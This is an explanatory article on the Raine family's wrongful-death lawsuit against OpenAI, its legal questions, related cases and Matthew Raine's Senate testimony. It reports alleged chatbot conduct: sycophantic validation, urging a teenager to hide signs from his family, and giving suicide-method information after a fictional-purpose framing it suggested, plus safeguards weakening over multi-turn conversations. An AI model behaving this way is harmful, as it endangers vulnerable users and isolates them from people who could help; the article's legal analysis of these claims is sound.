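# Matthew Raine's lawsuit against OpenAI and Senate testimony on chatbot harms to teenagers

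## The lawsuit and what the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine are a California couple whose 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT made Adam dependent on it and drew him away from his family, then gave him encouragement and technical information that contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility.

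Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues' *Complaint* (2025), which opened the case in San Francisco Superior Court, describes his conversations shifting over that autumn from geometry and Spanish to anxiety and numbness, and then, in December, to suicide. His parents did not know about the conversations until they searched his devices after he died, according to Edelson and colleagues' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which replaced the original on 22 October 2025. When Adam used ChatGPT, it ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and that handles text, images and audio.

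The Raines' lawsuit was the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. Some accounts call it the first over a chatbot, but in October 2024 a Florida mother had already sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over her son's death.

The Raines sued three OpenAI entities: the nonprofit parent, the subsidiary that builds and sells ChatGPT, and the subsidiary that owns the underlying technology. They also sued Altman personally, alleging that he sped up GPT-4o's launch and overrode safety staff. The complaint includes as defendants up to ten employees and ten investors whose names the Raines did not yet know.

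### The seven claims

Four of the seven claims come from product liability, the law on harm caused by products. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and they bring each allegation under both strict liability and negligence.

Under strict liability, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. A design defect is a flaw in how the maker planned the product, so every unit has it. California allows two ways to prove a design defect, and the family's lawyers plead both. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way. The family argues that nobody expects a homework helper to become a child's confidant and then instruct him in self-harm. The second test weighs the design's dangers against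 its benefits, and the case is stronger if the maker could have used a safer design. The lawyers cite outright refusals, which ChatGPT already gave to people asking for copyrighted text. Both tests assume that ChatGPT counts as a "product", which is an unsettled question for software.

The strict liability claim for failure to warn covers dangers that the maker knew of or could have known of, given the science of the time. The alleged dangers include psychological dependence and safety features that weaken in use. The Raines say that with a proper warning, they would have monitored or prevented Adam's use of ChatGPT, and Adam would have been more sceptical of it.

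Negligence concerns the company's conduct rather than the product itself. The Raines must show that OpenAI owed its users reasonable care, that harm to vulnerable users was foreseeable, and that a sensible company would have designed or labelled the product differently. Whichever standard applies, they must also show that the defect or missing warning was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, though it need not have been the only one.

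The fifth claim, against the OpenAI companies but not Altman, is brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show this, the lawyers argue that OpenAI's practices violated or evaded other California laws, which make it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, restrict psychotherapy to licensed people, and generally require a parent's involvement in a minor's counselling. The claim also requires a loss of money, so they cite the monthly fee that Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus from at least January 2025.

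The last two claims are a wrongful death claim and a survival action. The wrongful death claim would compensate the parents for their own losses, and it requires proof that the defendants' wrongful act or neglect caused Adam's death. The survival action lets the parents pursue the claims Adam could have brought had he lived, so it depends on the product and consumer claims succeeding.

The family seeks damages for Adam's suffering and financial losses before he died, for the loss of his companionship and future support, and for funeral costs. They also seek a refund of the subscription fees and punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. They have asked for a jury trial and have not named a total.

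The court orders they want would change ChatGPT for everyone:

- mandatory age verification, with parental consent and controls for minors
- automatic termination of a conversation when self-harm or suicide methods come up, and refusals that users cannot talk their way around
- reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
- prominent warnings about dependence, and no marketing to minors without safety disclosures
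- quarterly audits by an independent monitor

The body of the *First Amended Complaint* also asks OpenAI to delete models and training data derived from conversations with Adam and with other minors whose chats the company obtained without appropriate safeguards.

### How the design is supposed to have caused harm

The theory starts with GPT-4o's memory feature, which could save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. OpenAI switched it on by default, and Adam left it on. The lawyers say the system used it to build a profile of his beliefs and troubles and tailored its replies to that profile. The replies also used human-sounding phrases like "I understand" and "I'm here for you", which the lawyers argue a teenager can easily mistake for real care.

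The Raines also allege that ChatGPT was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with and validate whatever the user said. This is fairly harmless when the subject is a comic book, but they say ChatGPT affirmed Adam's darkest statements as it had affirmed his hobbies. It was also available at any hour, unlike a friend or parent. By March 2025, according to the lawyers, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, often past two in the morning.

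The Raines allege that ChatGPT came to displace Adam's family. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", while it had seen everything. When he wrote about leaving a sign where his family might find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. According to the filing, when he worried days before his death that his parents would feel guilty, ChatGPT told him that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write to them.

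These excerpts are the most damaging part of the case, but the lawyers picked them from thousands of exchanges. The original *Complaint* acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, but calls them perfunctory. The chats also cannot prove that OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory and a warm tone to foster dependence, because those features have ordinary uses too. Strict liability does not depend on motive, but punitive damages depend on it a great deal, and the evidence would probably have to come from inside the company.

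The *First Amended Complaint* uses figures from the chats to argue that OpenAI had the information to act. It counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. The ratio is limited evidence because the count does not separate replies that name a suicide hotline from replies that encourage suicide, and because chatbots tend to write at length.

The flagging figures bear more directly on what OpenAI could have known. Its moderation software scores messages for the probability that they contain self-harm and other harmful content. The lawyers say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that nothing ever ended a conversation or alerted anyone. Of the 377, 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent, so slightly more than half scored 50 percent or lower. A company could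 reasonably hesitate over one such message, but dozens from one account are much harder to explain away, especially when ChatGPT's own memory had recorded that the user was 16. However, the last image Adam uploaded scored zero for self-harm risk. This suggests the detector failed, which helps the family show a defect but does less to show that OpenAI saw the danger and ignored it.

The lawyers also argue that OpenAI plainly knew how to stop a conversation, since ChatGPT refuses to reproduce books still under copyright. That example shows ChatGPT declining a single request, which is a different mechanism from automatically ending a conversation. It is better evidence that firm refusals were feasible than that automatic termination was.

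According to the filing, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model the next day. The Raines' lawyers say, citing press reports, that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for "red teaming", the deliberate search for ways a system can cause harm. They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

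A longer review might not have caught this problem, because the kind of testing seems to matter more here than the amount. The team that called the process "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks, which have little to do with a teenager's late-night conversations. More relevant are the test results the lawyers cite from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on refusing self-harm instructions when testers sent one harmful prompt at a time, but 73.5 percent when they held a conversation over several turns. If OpenAI relied on single prompts in 2024, as the lawyers infer, several more months of the same test would have missed the weakness too.

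### The amended complaint and OpenAI's rules

In August the Raines' lawyers described the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, as rules "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". In October they dropped those words and made the rules central to their accusation. They now alleged that OpenAI, to keep users talking, had deliberately weakened its suicide safeguards twice before Adam died.

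The lawyers describe this as a move from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Ostrovsky (2025) reported for TIME, in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, that the change could raise the damages. It also requires the lawyers to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. Despite the word "intentional," they don't have to show that OpenAI wanted anyone hurt. The phrase in the filing is "conscious disregard" for the safety of minors.

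The alleged sequence of events begins with guidelines dated July 2022, which listed self-harm among several kinds of inappropriate content and called for a refusal "such as 'I can't answer that'". The lawyers read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they reproduce is narrower. It concerns users who request inappropriate content, and it defines the self-harm category as "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Someone who writes that they feel suicidal is not obviously requesting that. OpenAI also said in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that it was publishing only a portion of the guidelines, on political and controversial topics. It is therefore unclear whether the refusal rule covered conversations like Adam's.

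On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI published the first Model Spec. In it, OpenAI instructed the model to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and said the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". In a press sheet for the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the family's side calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm a secondary one.

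OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) puts the ban on encouraging self-harm above the instruction to stay in the conversation, the reverse of the order the Raines allege. It divides instructions into rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm" is a rule. Staying in the conversation is a default, and the same passage refers back to the rule. In a worked example, a user asks for suicide methods, and the assistant declines in the approved answer.

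The February 2025 revision came two months before Adam's death. The family's side says in its press sheet that OpenAI downgraded the ban on encouragement to an instruction to "take care in risky situations". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses "Take extra care in risky situations" as a section heading, and that section contains the old ban in the same words. The ban has "platform" authority, the highest level in the document, while the instruction to "never change or quit the conversation" has only "user" authority, so the ban takes precedence if the two conflict. Ostrovsky also noted that the ban had survived. The lawyers concede this in the amended complaint but argue that OpenAI knew the ban did not work.

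Part of the allegation holds up. The 2025 version introduced a list of "disallowed content" that included weapons capable of mass casualties but not self-harm. The 2024 version had covered both under its heading on hazardous information. The instruction on quitting the conversation also changed from "should not" to "never". A reader could fairly take this as a change of emphasis, but it falls far short of removing the self-harm prohibition. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI gave customizability and intellectual freedom as its reasons and said that guardrails against real harm remained in place.

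Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, argues more simply that the two instructions contradict each other. "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems," he told Ostrovsky. The instructions are logically compatible, since a chatbot can decline to discuss methods and keep talking. The approved answer in the 2025 document refuses, gives the number of the US crisis line, 988, and offers to listen. But ChatGPT does not apply rules the way a lawyer or a conventional program does. OpenAI planned to use the first Model Spec as guidance for the people whose ratings train its models, and it has described that kind of training as "more similar to training a dog than to ordinary programming". Two compatible instructions can still conflict in a model that has learned them from examples, especially over hundreds of messages.

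If the lawyers quote the chats accurately, ChatGPT's replies violated OpenAI's written rules. That is good evidence that the product was defective, since it did not behave as OpenAI specified, but weaker evidence for the amended theory that OpenAI chose the behaviour. To support that theory, the family would need to show that OpenAI knew the ban was failing in practice and still left the instruction to keep talking in place. The lawyers allege this, but partly "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but has not yet been able to prove.

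### What the timing can show

The press sheet gives figures for Adam's use before and after the February change. In January he had a few dozen chats a day, and 1.6 percent of them contained self-harm language. By March he had 200 chats a day, and the share containing self-harm language was 11 percent. By April he had 300 a day, and the share was 17 percent.

These numbers are hard to square with the flagging figures. At 300 chats a day, 17 percent is about 50 a day, which over the first eleven days of April would exceed the 377 flags for the whole period. Either the two counts measure different things or 300 was a peak and not an average. (The amended complaint supports both readings, with "more than 300 per day by April" in one place and over 300 "in a single day" in another.)

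Even if the numbers were exact, the sequence of events would not establish the cause. A teenager whose condition is worsening may use a chatbot more, and write about suicide more, whatever the chatbot's rules are. In the family's own chronology, ChatGPT was discussing methods with Adam by January, before the February revision, and weekly flags started from a low level in December. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly four months after the May 2024 change, so his chats offer no comparison from before it.

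The publication dates also don't reliably show when ChatGPT changed. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though it had based parts of it on documents already in use. In February 2025, it wrote that its live models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Training records, and data from many users before and after a model change, would be far better evidence than one account's history.

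### Staying in the conversation or refusing

Underneath the dispute over wording is a real question about what a chatbot should do when someone tells it they are thinking of suicide.

OpenAI's examples favor continuing the conversation. The answers it marks as wrong include a curt "I am not a therapist" followed by a hotline number, and a change of subject. This is presumably because a person who has just disclosed something so hard may take a flat refusal as rejection and not try anyone else. A system that continues the conversation can keep directing the person towards help, which the 2022 formula, "I can't answer that", does not do.

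The first argument for refusing is that a chatbot cannot check on the person or fetch anyone unless its maker builds in a route to a human being, and a long, sympathetic exchange may replace a conversation with someone who could do so. The *First Amended Complaint* also quotes a post from the day the Raines sued, in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". An instruction never to leave keeps the user in such an interaction.

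According to the family's lawyers, a group of clinicians proposed in a September 2025 open letter that ChatGPT should respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by immediately stating that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then directing them to someone they trust and to 988. The lawyers cite the letter in support of restoring the old refusal rule, but the clinicians' proposal goes further than that rule did. It is also milder than the automatic termination the family wants from the court, which would cut off a user who mentions a method while grieving for a friend as well as one who is in danger.

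## OpenAI's defence and the legal questions

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. In an answer, a defendant responds to the allegations and lists its defences, without yet asking the judge to decide anything. OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but, according to Insurance Journal (2025), argued that a full reading of his chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT".

OpenAI's argument that Adam was at serious risk long before he used ChatGPT relies mostly on what he himself wrote. He told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. In his last weeks, he told it that he had repeatedly asked people for help, including people he trusted, and that they had ignored him. ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

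The family's own *First Amended Complaint* supports part of this, since it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But that history does not rule out a later cause of his death, and a user who discloses suicidal thoughts needs more care.

The claim that people ignored Adam is weaker because it comes from his own messages, which show how he felt but are poor evidence of what others knew or did. The family also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his feeling of being ignored. When Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT replied that it was "okay—and honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about that kind of pain.

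### Whether the referrals were enough

The strongest fact in OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT referred Adam to help, which the family's lawyers do not flatly deny. The lawyers describe a pattern in which Adam said he was about to end his life and ChatGPT gently suggested that he reach out for help, then continued the conversation.

Both accounts can be true, because ChatGPT could have made many referrals and still left many dangerous messages without one. If it made 100 referrals, each in reply to a different one of the 377 messages flagged for self-harm, only about a quarter of those messages got a referral. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI says "more than 100", or lower, because some referrals may have come in the same exchange.

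The dispute is therefore about whether a referral is enough when the conversation continues. The *First Amended Complaint* describes an exchange in which ChatGPT at first resisted a question about methods and gave crisis resources, then answered the question after Adam said he was building a character. Nobody would blame a friend for suggesting a crisis line and continuing to talk, but the family objects that ChatGPT also helped Adam with methods.

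### The terms of use and the missing context

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, which relays an NBC News report on the company's answer to the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers suggest that, to the extent that the death has any "cause", it may be "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

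Edelson replied for the family that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The long list of kinds of misuse is partly routine, because defendants can lose a defence that they leave out of an answer. Still, misuse defeats a product claim in California only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. (A jury can also reduce damages for a user's own share of the fault.)

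OpenAI probably could have foreseen this, because ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age and OpenAI had written instructions for conversations with suicidal users. According to International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine*, OpenAI's terms forbid users even to discuss suicide or self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI banned conversations that its Model Spec told the model to continue. Gizmodo describes a narrower ban, on using ChatGPT for self-harm, which would avoid the contradiction.

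The allegation that Adam bypassed the safeguards is stronger, since he did claim a fictional purpose. But according to the *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT had just invited him to say whether he was asking for a piece of writing. A safeguard that a teenager can get past with one sentence suggested by the product looks more like a defect than misuse.

OpenAI also objects to how the original complaint quoted the chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the quotations were "selective portions" that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. This suggests that the Raines are not trying to hide the context, though much depends on which part they want to keep private.

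The criticism is fair, but OpenAI's total of more than 100 referrals is also selective, because it leaves out what ChatGPT wrote after them. If ChatGPT did discourage Adam from leaving a sign that his family might find, good replies elsewhere would not make that reply safe.

### The request about Adam's memorial

The dispute over context also covered Adam's life outside ChatGPT. In discovery, when each side must hand over evidence the other requests, OpenAI asked for attendance lists, videos and eulogies from his memorial. The family's lawyers called this harassment.

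Adam's relationships are relevant to the case because the Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated him from people close to him, and they seek compensation for the loss of his companionship. OpenAI is entitled to test both claims, and to do so it needs to know who his friends were and how often he saw them. An attendance list would help to identify witnesses.

OpenAI could identify Adam's friends and teachers more directly by asking his parents to name them. Requests for eulogies and videos are harder to justify, because these mostly record what people felt after his death, while the case depends on what they saw in the months before it. OpenAI said in its December update that it seeks only information relevant to the case.

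### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

Strict liability applies to products but generally not to services. In the coordinated proceeding that now includes the Raines' case, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for calling ChatGPT a service. People use it to get information and advice, it writes a different reply for each of them, and OpenAI runs it continuously on its own computers. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California trial judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" and dismissed a negligent-design claim. But the judge's reason was that Facebook connects its users to each other, which ChatGPT does not do.

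The family can argue that OpenAI designs ChatGPT, gives it version numbers and sells it to millions of people in the same form. Some judges have looked at individual features instead of classifying a whole platform. A federal judge in Northern California did this in 2023, in litigation over teenagers' addiction to social media.

A federal judge in Florida took a similar approach in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case the mother brought over her son's death. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service, but the judge treated it as a product for the mother's claims because they focused on specific design features. This is the most helpful ruling the Raines have, but it came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the allegations are true, and it does not bind a California court.

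National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the case will end if a court accepts OpenAI's label. That seems too strong. The two strict liability claims would probably fail, and *Jacobs* shows that a negligent-design claim could fail too. But service providers also owe reasonable care, so the family could still argue ordinary negligence.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, what counts as its design is unclear. The National Law Review's article on the consolidation quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival AI company Anthropic, as saying that a programmer decides what a video game character will say, but nobody knows precisely why a generative model produces one word rather than another. An AI company could therefore argue that no one designed a given reply, and that nobody can identify a safer design that would have prevented it. The Raines have a stronger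 argument about things OpenAI's staff did choose, such as switching memory on by default or letting a conversation continue after repeated self-harm flags.

### Does Section 230 cover text the model writes?

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. Under this law, a person defamed on a social network can usually sue the author but not the network. OpenAI contends that Section 230 bars the Raines' claims, according to International Business Times UK. Both National Law Review articles, from May 2026, discuss it only as a defence that AI companies may or will probably use, but OpenAI had raised it six months earlier.

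OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT produces nothing from scratch. It learned from text that other people wrote, and it responds to users' prompts. Section 230 generally protects search engines, which also select and rearrange other people's material.

A company loses Section 230's protection for content that it helps to create, which makes the defence difficult for OpenAI. The law can protect a search engine that links to a harmful page, because somebody else wrote the page. Adam wrote the prompts, but the Raines are suing over the replies, which OpenAI's own product generated.

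*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* calls the defence highly unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now target design features rather than content. For the Raines, the argument that OpenAI is the author of ChatGPT's output looks stronger. Much of their evidence consists of content, and a judge could well ask whether a claim about "design" is really a claim about what ChatGPT wrote. That question matters much less if OpenAI is legally the author. *Garcia* does not settle the issue, because the ruling dealt with other defences.

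### Does the First Amendment protect it?

Character.AI raised the First Amendment defence in *Garcia*. It argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot generates, and that holding the company liable would interfere with that right. This argument does not depend on the chatbot having rights of its own.

The judge agreed that Character.AI could assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported this as a rejection of the defence, which goes further than the judge did. The ruling left open whether evidence about how the chatbot works might show that its output is speech, whether the chatbot was defective, and whether it caused the boy's death. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, so courts will probably have to decide these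 questions in another case.

Commentators expect a First Amendment defence, but the reported parts of OpenAI's answer do not include one. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* suggests that the question could soon reach the US Supreme Court.

The best argument for protecting chatbot replies as free speech is that users could lose access to useful conversations. People ask chatbots about depression, grief and death for good reasons, and companies might block those subjects entirely if every bad reply could lead to a damages award. The argument against protection is that free speech law normally covers what somebody has chosen to express, and nobody at OpenAI chose or knew about the sentences Adam received.

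The free-speech defence would also be hard to reconcile with Section 230. OpenAI would have to stress its role in shaping ChatGPT's replies to claim them as its own expression, but say that the content came from others to claim immunity. Lawyers can plead inconsistent defences, and relying on users' right to receive speech avoids some of the conflict, but a judge is likely to notice the inconsistency.

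### How do you prove what caused a suicide?

The claim requires only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, so his earlier suicidal thoughts cannot defeat it on their own. OpenAI has to persuade a jury that ChatGPT made no substantial difference.

California law on suicide helps OpenAI somewhat. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a state appeal court held that a merely negligent defendant may escape liability for a person's suicide if the person understood the act and could control it, because the suicide can then count as an independent act. The court made exceptions where the negligence had produced an uncontrollable impulse and where the defendant had intended to cause serious mental distress. The amended complaint's allegation of "conscious disregard" probably doesn't meet the second exception, since disregarding a danger is different from intending distress.

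The family can reply that Adam's act was not independent. The rule fits a defendant who injures someone and is absent when that person later dies by suicide, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed Adam's plans with him for months and gave him practical information in the hours before he died.

OpenAI would also have difficulty saying that it had no warning. In a Florida lawsuit over a university shooting, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, but Adam told ChatGPT what he was planning. OpenAI can respond that no human read those messages, though its software was scoring them for self-harm.

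The family still has to show what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently, and their argument depends on which failure they blame. If they blame the information about methods, OpenAI can argue that Adam would have found it elsewhere. If they blame his isolation, a jury has to judge whether he would otherwise have confided in someone, and his friends' testimony would be relevant. The effect of the missing alert may be the easiest to prove, because his parents lived with him and say they would have acted had they known. But a claim based on the missing alert requires a duty to tell them, and OpenAI introduced alerts for parents only after the Raines sued.

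The family's claims about features, such as memory and a warm tone, fit product law and are less exposed to defences based on speech. But those features are the hardest to connect to one death, since millions of people used them without coming to harm. ChatGPT's messages to Adam are much easier to connect to his death, but OpenAI also has the best chance of presenting them as speech.

### One judge for many cases

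On 6 November 2025, seven more plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in California. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which specialise in harm from technology, brought the cases. Four concern the deaths of people aged 17 to 48, and three come from adults who say ChatGPT caused their delusions. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits blame ChatGPT even for harm to people with no earlier mental health problems. If the plaintiffs can prove that, OpenAI's argument about Adam's history will not apply to those cases.

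The lawyers then asked for one judge to handle the seven suits and the Raines' together. In their petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they argued that all eight cases involve the same defendants and the same model, GPT-4o, and that separate judges might issue inconsistent rulings. The lawyers expected to need testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

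OpenAI supported the petition. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a later case, opposed it. The order does not give their reasons, but the Raines had the oldest case and the most to lose from waiting for the others. They also had their own lawyers. Tech Justice had worked on their original complaint but no longer represented them.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026 and included four newer cases, bringing the total to 12. The order paused all of them until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, neither side could file discovery motions or challenge the legal basis of a claim, but both still had to try to resolve their existing discovery disputes. OpenAI had separately asked for a pause, and the order made that request unnecessary.

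Coordination lets one judge manage evidence and legal arguments for all the lawsuits at once, but the cases remain separate and the Raines can still have their own trial. The plaintiffs gain from sharing the cost of obtaining OpenAI's internal records, but an early ruling that ChatGPT is a service would hurt all of them. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it expected more cases and asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

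More cases followed, and at a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the total could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By then Microsoft was a defendant too. In early August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, a fifth as liaison, and a steering committee of six. He warned that he would change the team if its members failed to cooperate (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

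State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can pursue a claim about misleading statements without proving what caused any one death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. Also on 14 October, Tech Justice and its partners filed four more private suits, which they expect to join the California proceeding.

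As of early December 2026, no one had reported a trial date or settlement in the Raines' case, or a ruling on whether their claims are legally sound.

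## What Matthew Raine told the Senate and asked for

On 16 September 2025, three weeks after suing OpenAI, Matthew Raine testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism as Adam's father and co-founder of the Adam Raine Foundation. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the hearing alongside the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Richard Durbin of Illinois.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists four other witnesses. Megan Garcia and a Texan listed as Jane Doe were mothers suing Character.AI. Garcia's Florida case preceded the Raines', and Doe's son was in residential treatment after harming himself. The others were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, and Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association.

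No company testified. Hawley said he had invited company representatives and had personally asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to come or send someone. He did not say whether he had invited OpenAI. Senator Marsha Blackburn read out her office phone number twice and told the companies to call.

Because they were absent, nobody questioned Raine's account or argued against his proposals. The senators who spoke, from both parties, sided with the parents. The hearing therefore did little to test whether Raine was right, though it is a good record of what he wanted.

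### From homework helper to "suicide coach"

Raine spoke for about five minutes and submitted a longer *Written Testimony* (2025). In both, he said ChatGPT began as a homework helper, became a confidant and ended as a "suicide coach". He cited chat excerpts and word counts from the lawsuit as evidence.

He also said he and his wife had no warning. They believed ChatGPT was a study tool, and when they got into Adam's phone after his death, they expected to find bullying. When Durbin asked the parents what early signs they had seen, Raine said that Adam had avoided him for the last 30 to 45 days of his life, but that he had thought Adam was just angry with him. Many parents of teenagers would have thought the same, which is a fair reason not to make parents the main safeguard.

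In his written statement, Raine added that OpenAI's own systems flagged messages like Adam's and that the company told neither parents nor the authorities. He left this out of his speech, though he kept the word counts, which are weaker evidence.

His last complaint was about OpenAI's response to the lawsuit. The company had announced improvements and given itself 120 days to work on them. Raine called the promises vague and pointed out that OpenAI, which he accused of squeezing safety testing into a week, now wanted months to fix the result. He wasn't asking only for faster fixes, which OpenAI could argue would be no better than rushed testing. The company could also have withdrawn the model while it worked on the fixes.

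Raine wrote that his family's "one request" was for OpenAI and Altman to "guarantee to families throughout our country that ChatGPT is safe". If the company can't do that, he wrote, "it must pull GPT-4o from the market today".

Raine asked for a guarantee covering all of ChatGPT, but the withdrawal he asked for covers only GPT-4o, one of the models that run it. In *Written Testimony* for the same hearing, Torney (2025) described ChatGPT agreeing with a tester who claimed to receive advice from a council of gods. ChatGPT was running the newer GPT-5 at the time, so removing GPT-4o would not have fixed this problem.

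A company also cannot guarantee that a system which writes a new reply every time will never write a harmful one, so the request, taken literally, is for withdrawal. A looser reading is that OpenAI should have to show that ChatGPT is safe before selling it, as drug makers do, instead of leaving families to prove harm afterwards.

### Where the figure of 1,500 a week comes from

Raine also wrote that, by Altman's estimate, 1,500 ChatGPT users a week "could be talking explicitly about suicide" with it before killing themselves. Altman gave the number in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, dated 10 September 2025 in The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025). He started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and said that about 10 percent of the world was talking to ChatGPT:

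15,000 × 10% = 1,500

Altman's starting figure is slightly high. Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, cites the World Health Organization's total of about 720,000 suicides a year, or roughly 13,800 a week. That would make his result about 1,380.

The bigger problem is that Altman estimated the number rather than counting cases in ChatGPT's records. He assumed that ChatGPT users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, but they differ from the world's population in age, income and country, so the estimate could be too high or too low. He qualified it with "assuming this is right" and guessed that these people "probably talked about it"; Raine added the word "explicitly".

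The figure of 1,500 a week estimates how many people who die by suicide use ChatGPT, not how many deaths ChatGPT caused. It assumes that a tenth of them use ChatGPT because a tenth of the world does, so it would be the same whether ChatGPT pushed people towards suicide, held them back or made no difference. The number is still large enough that if even a modest share of those people confide in ChatGPT, the quality of its replies matters a great deal. Altman admitted that it could perhaps "have said something better".

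Raine then wrote that OpenAI and Altman "know who these people are". The estimate can't show that, because it isn't tied to specific accounts. OpenAI's self-harm flags could identify an account like Adam's, but they could not predict which flagged users would die. Most people who think about suicide do not die by it, but OpenAI would have a reason to act even without being able to predict a death.

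### His written answers

After the hearing, two Democratic senators, Cory Booker and Adam Schiff, sent Raine written questions for the record, the answers to which are published. He replied in *Questions for the Record* on 21 October 2025, the day before the family filed its amended complaint. His answers closely follow the lawsuit. He called keeping the user engaged ChatGPT's "primary directive", a phrase his side also used to present the amended complaint.

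His firmest demand was that conversations about self-harm "should not take place between minors and ChatGPT, period". This was a minimum, since at the hearing he had asked why young people need AI companionship at all, and said he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son.

Booker asked how a system for notifying parents should work. Raine answered that OpenAI had never contacted the family and should have designed ChatGPT to be safe from the ground up, but he did not propose a system. He had told the senators that parental controls were "the very, very minimum", and in his written answers he called it "offensive" to shift responsibility to parents for a product that endangers its users.

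Raine wanted Congress to require safety testing, enforce transparency and impose real penalties. He also wanted Altman to testify on whether he believes GPT-4o is safe and, if not, whether he would withdraw it immediately. At the hearing, Raine had also opposed a federal law to stop states from regulating AI.

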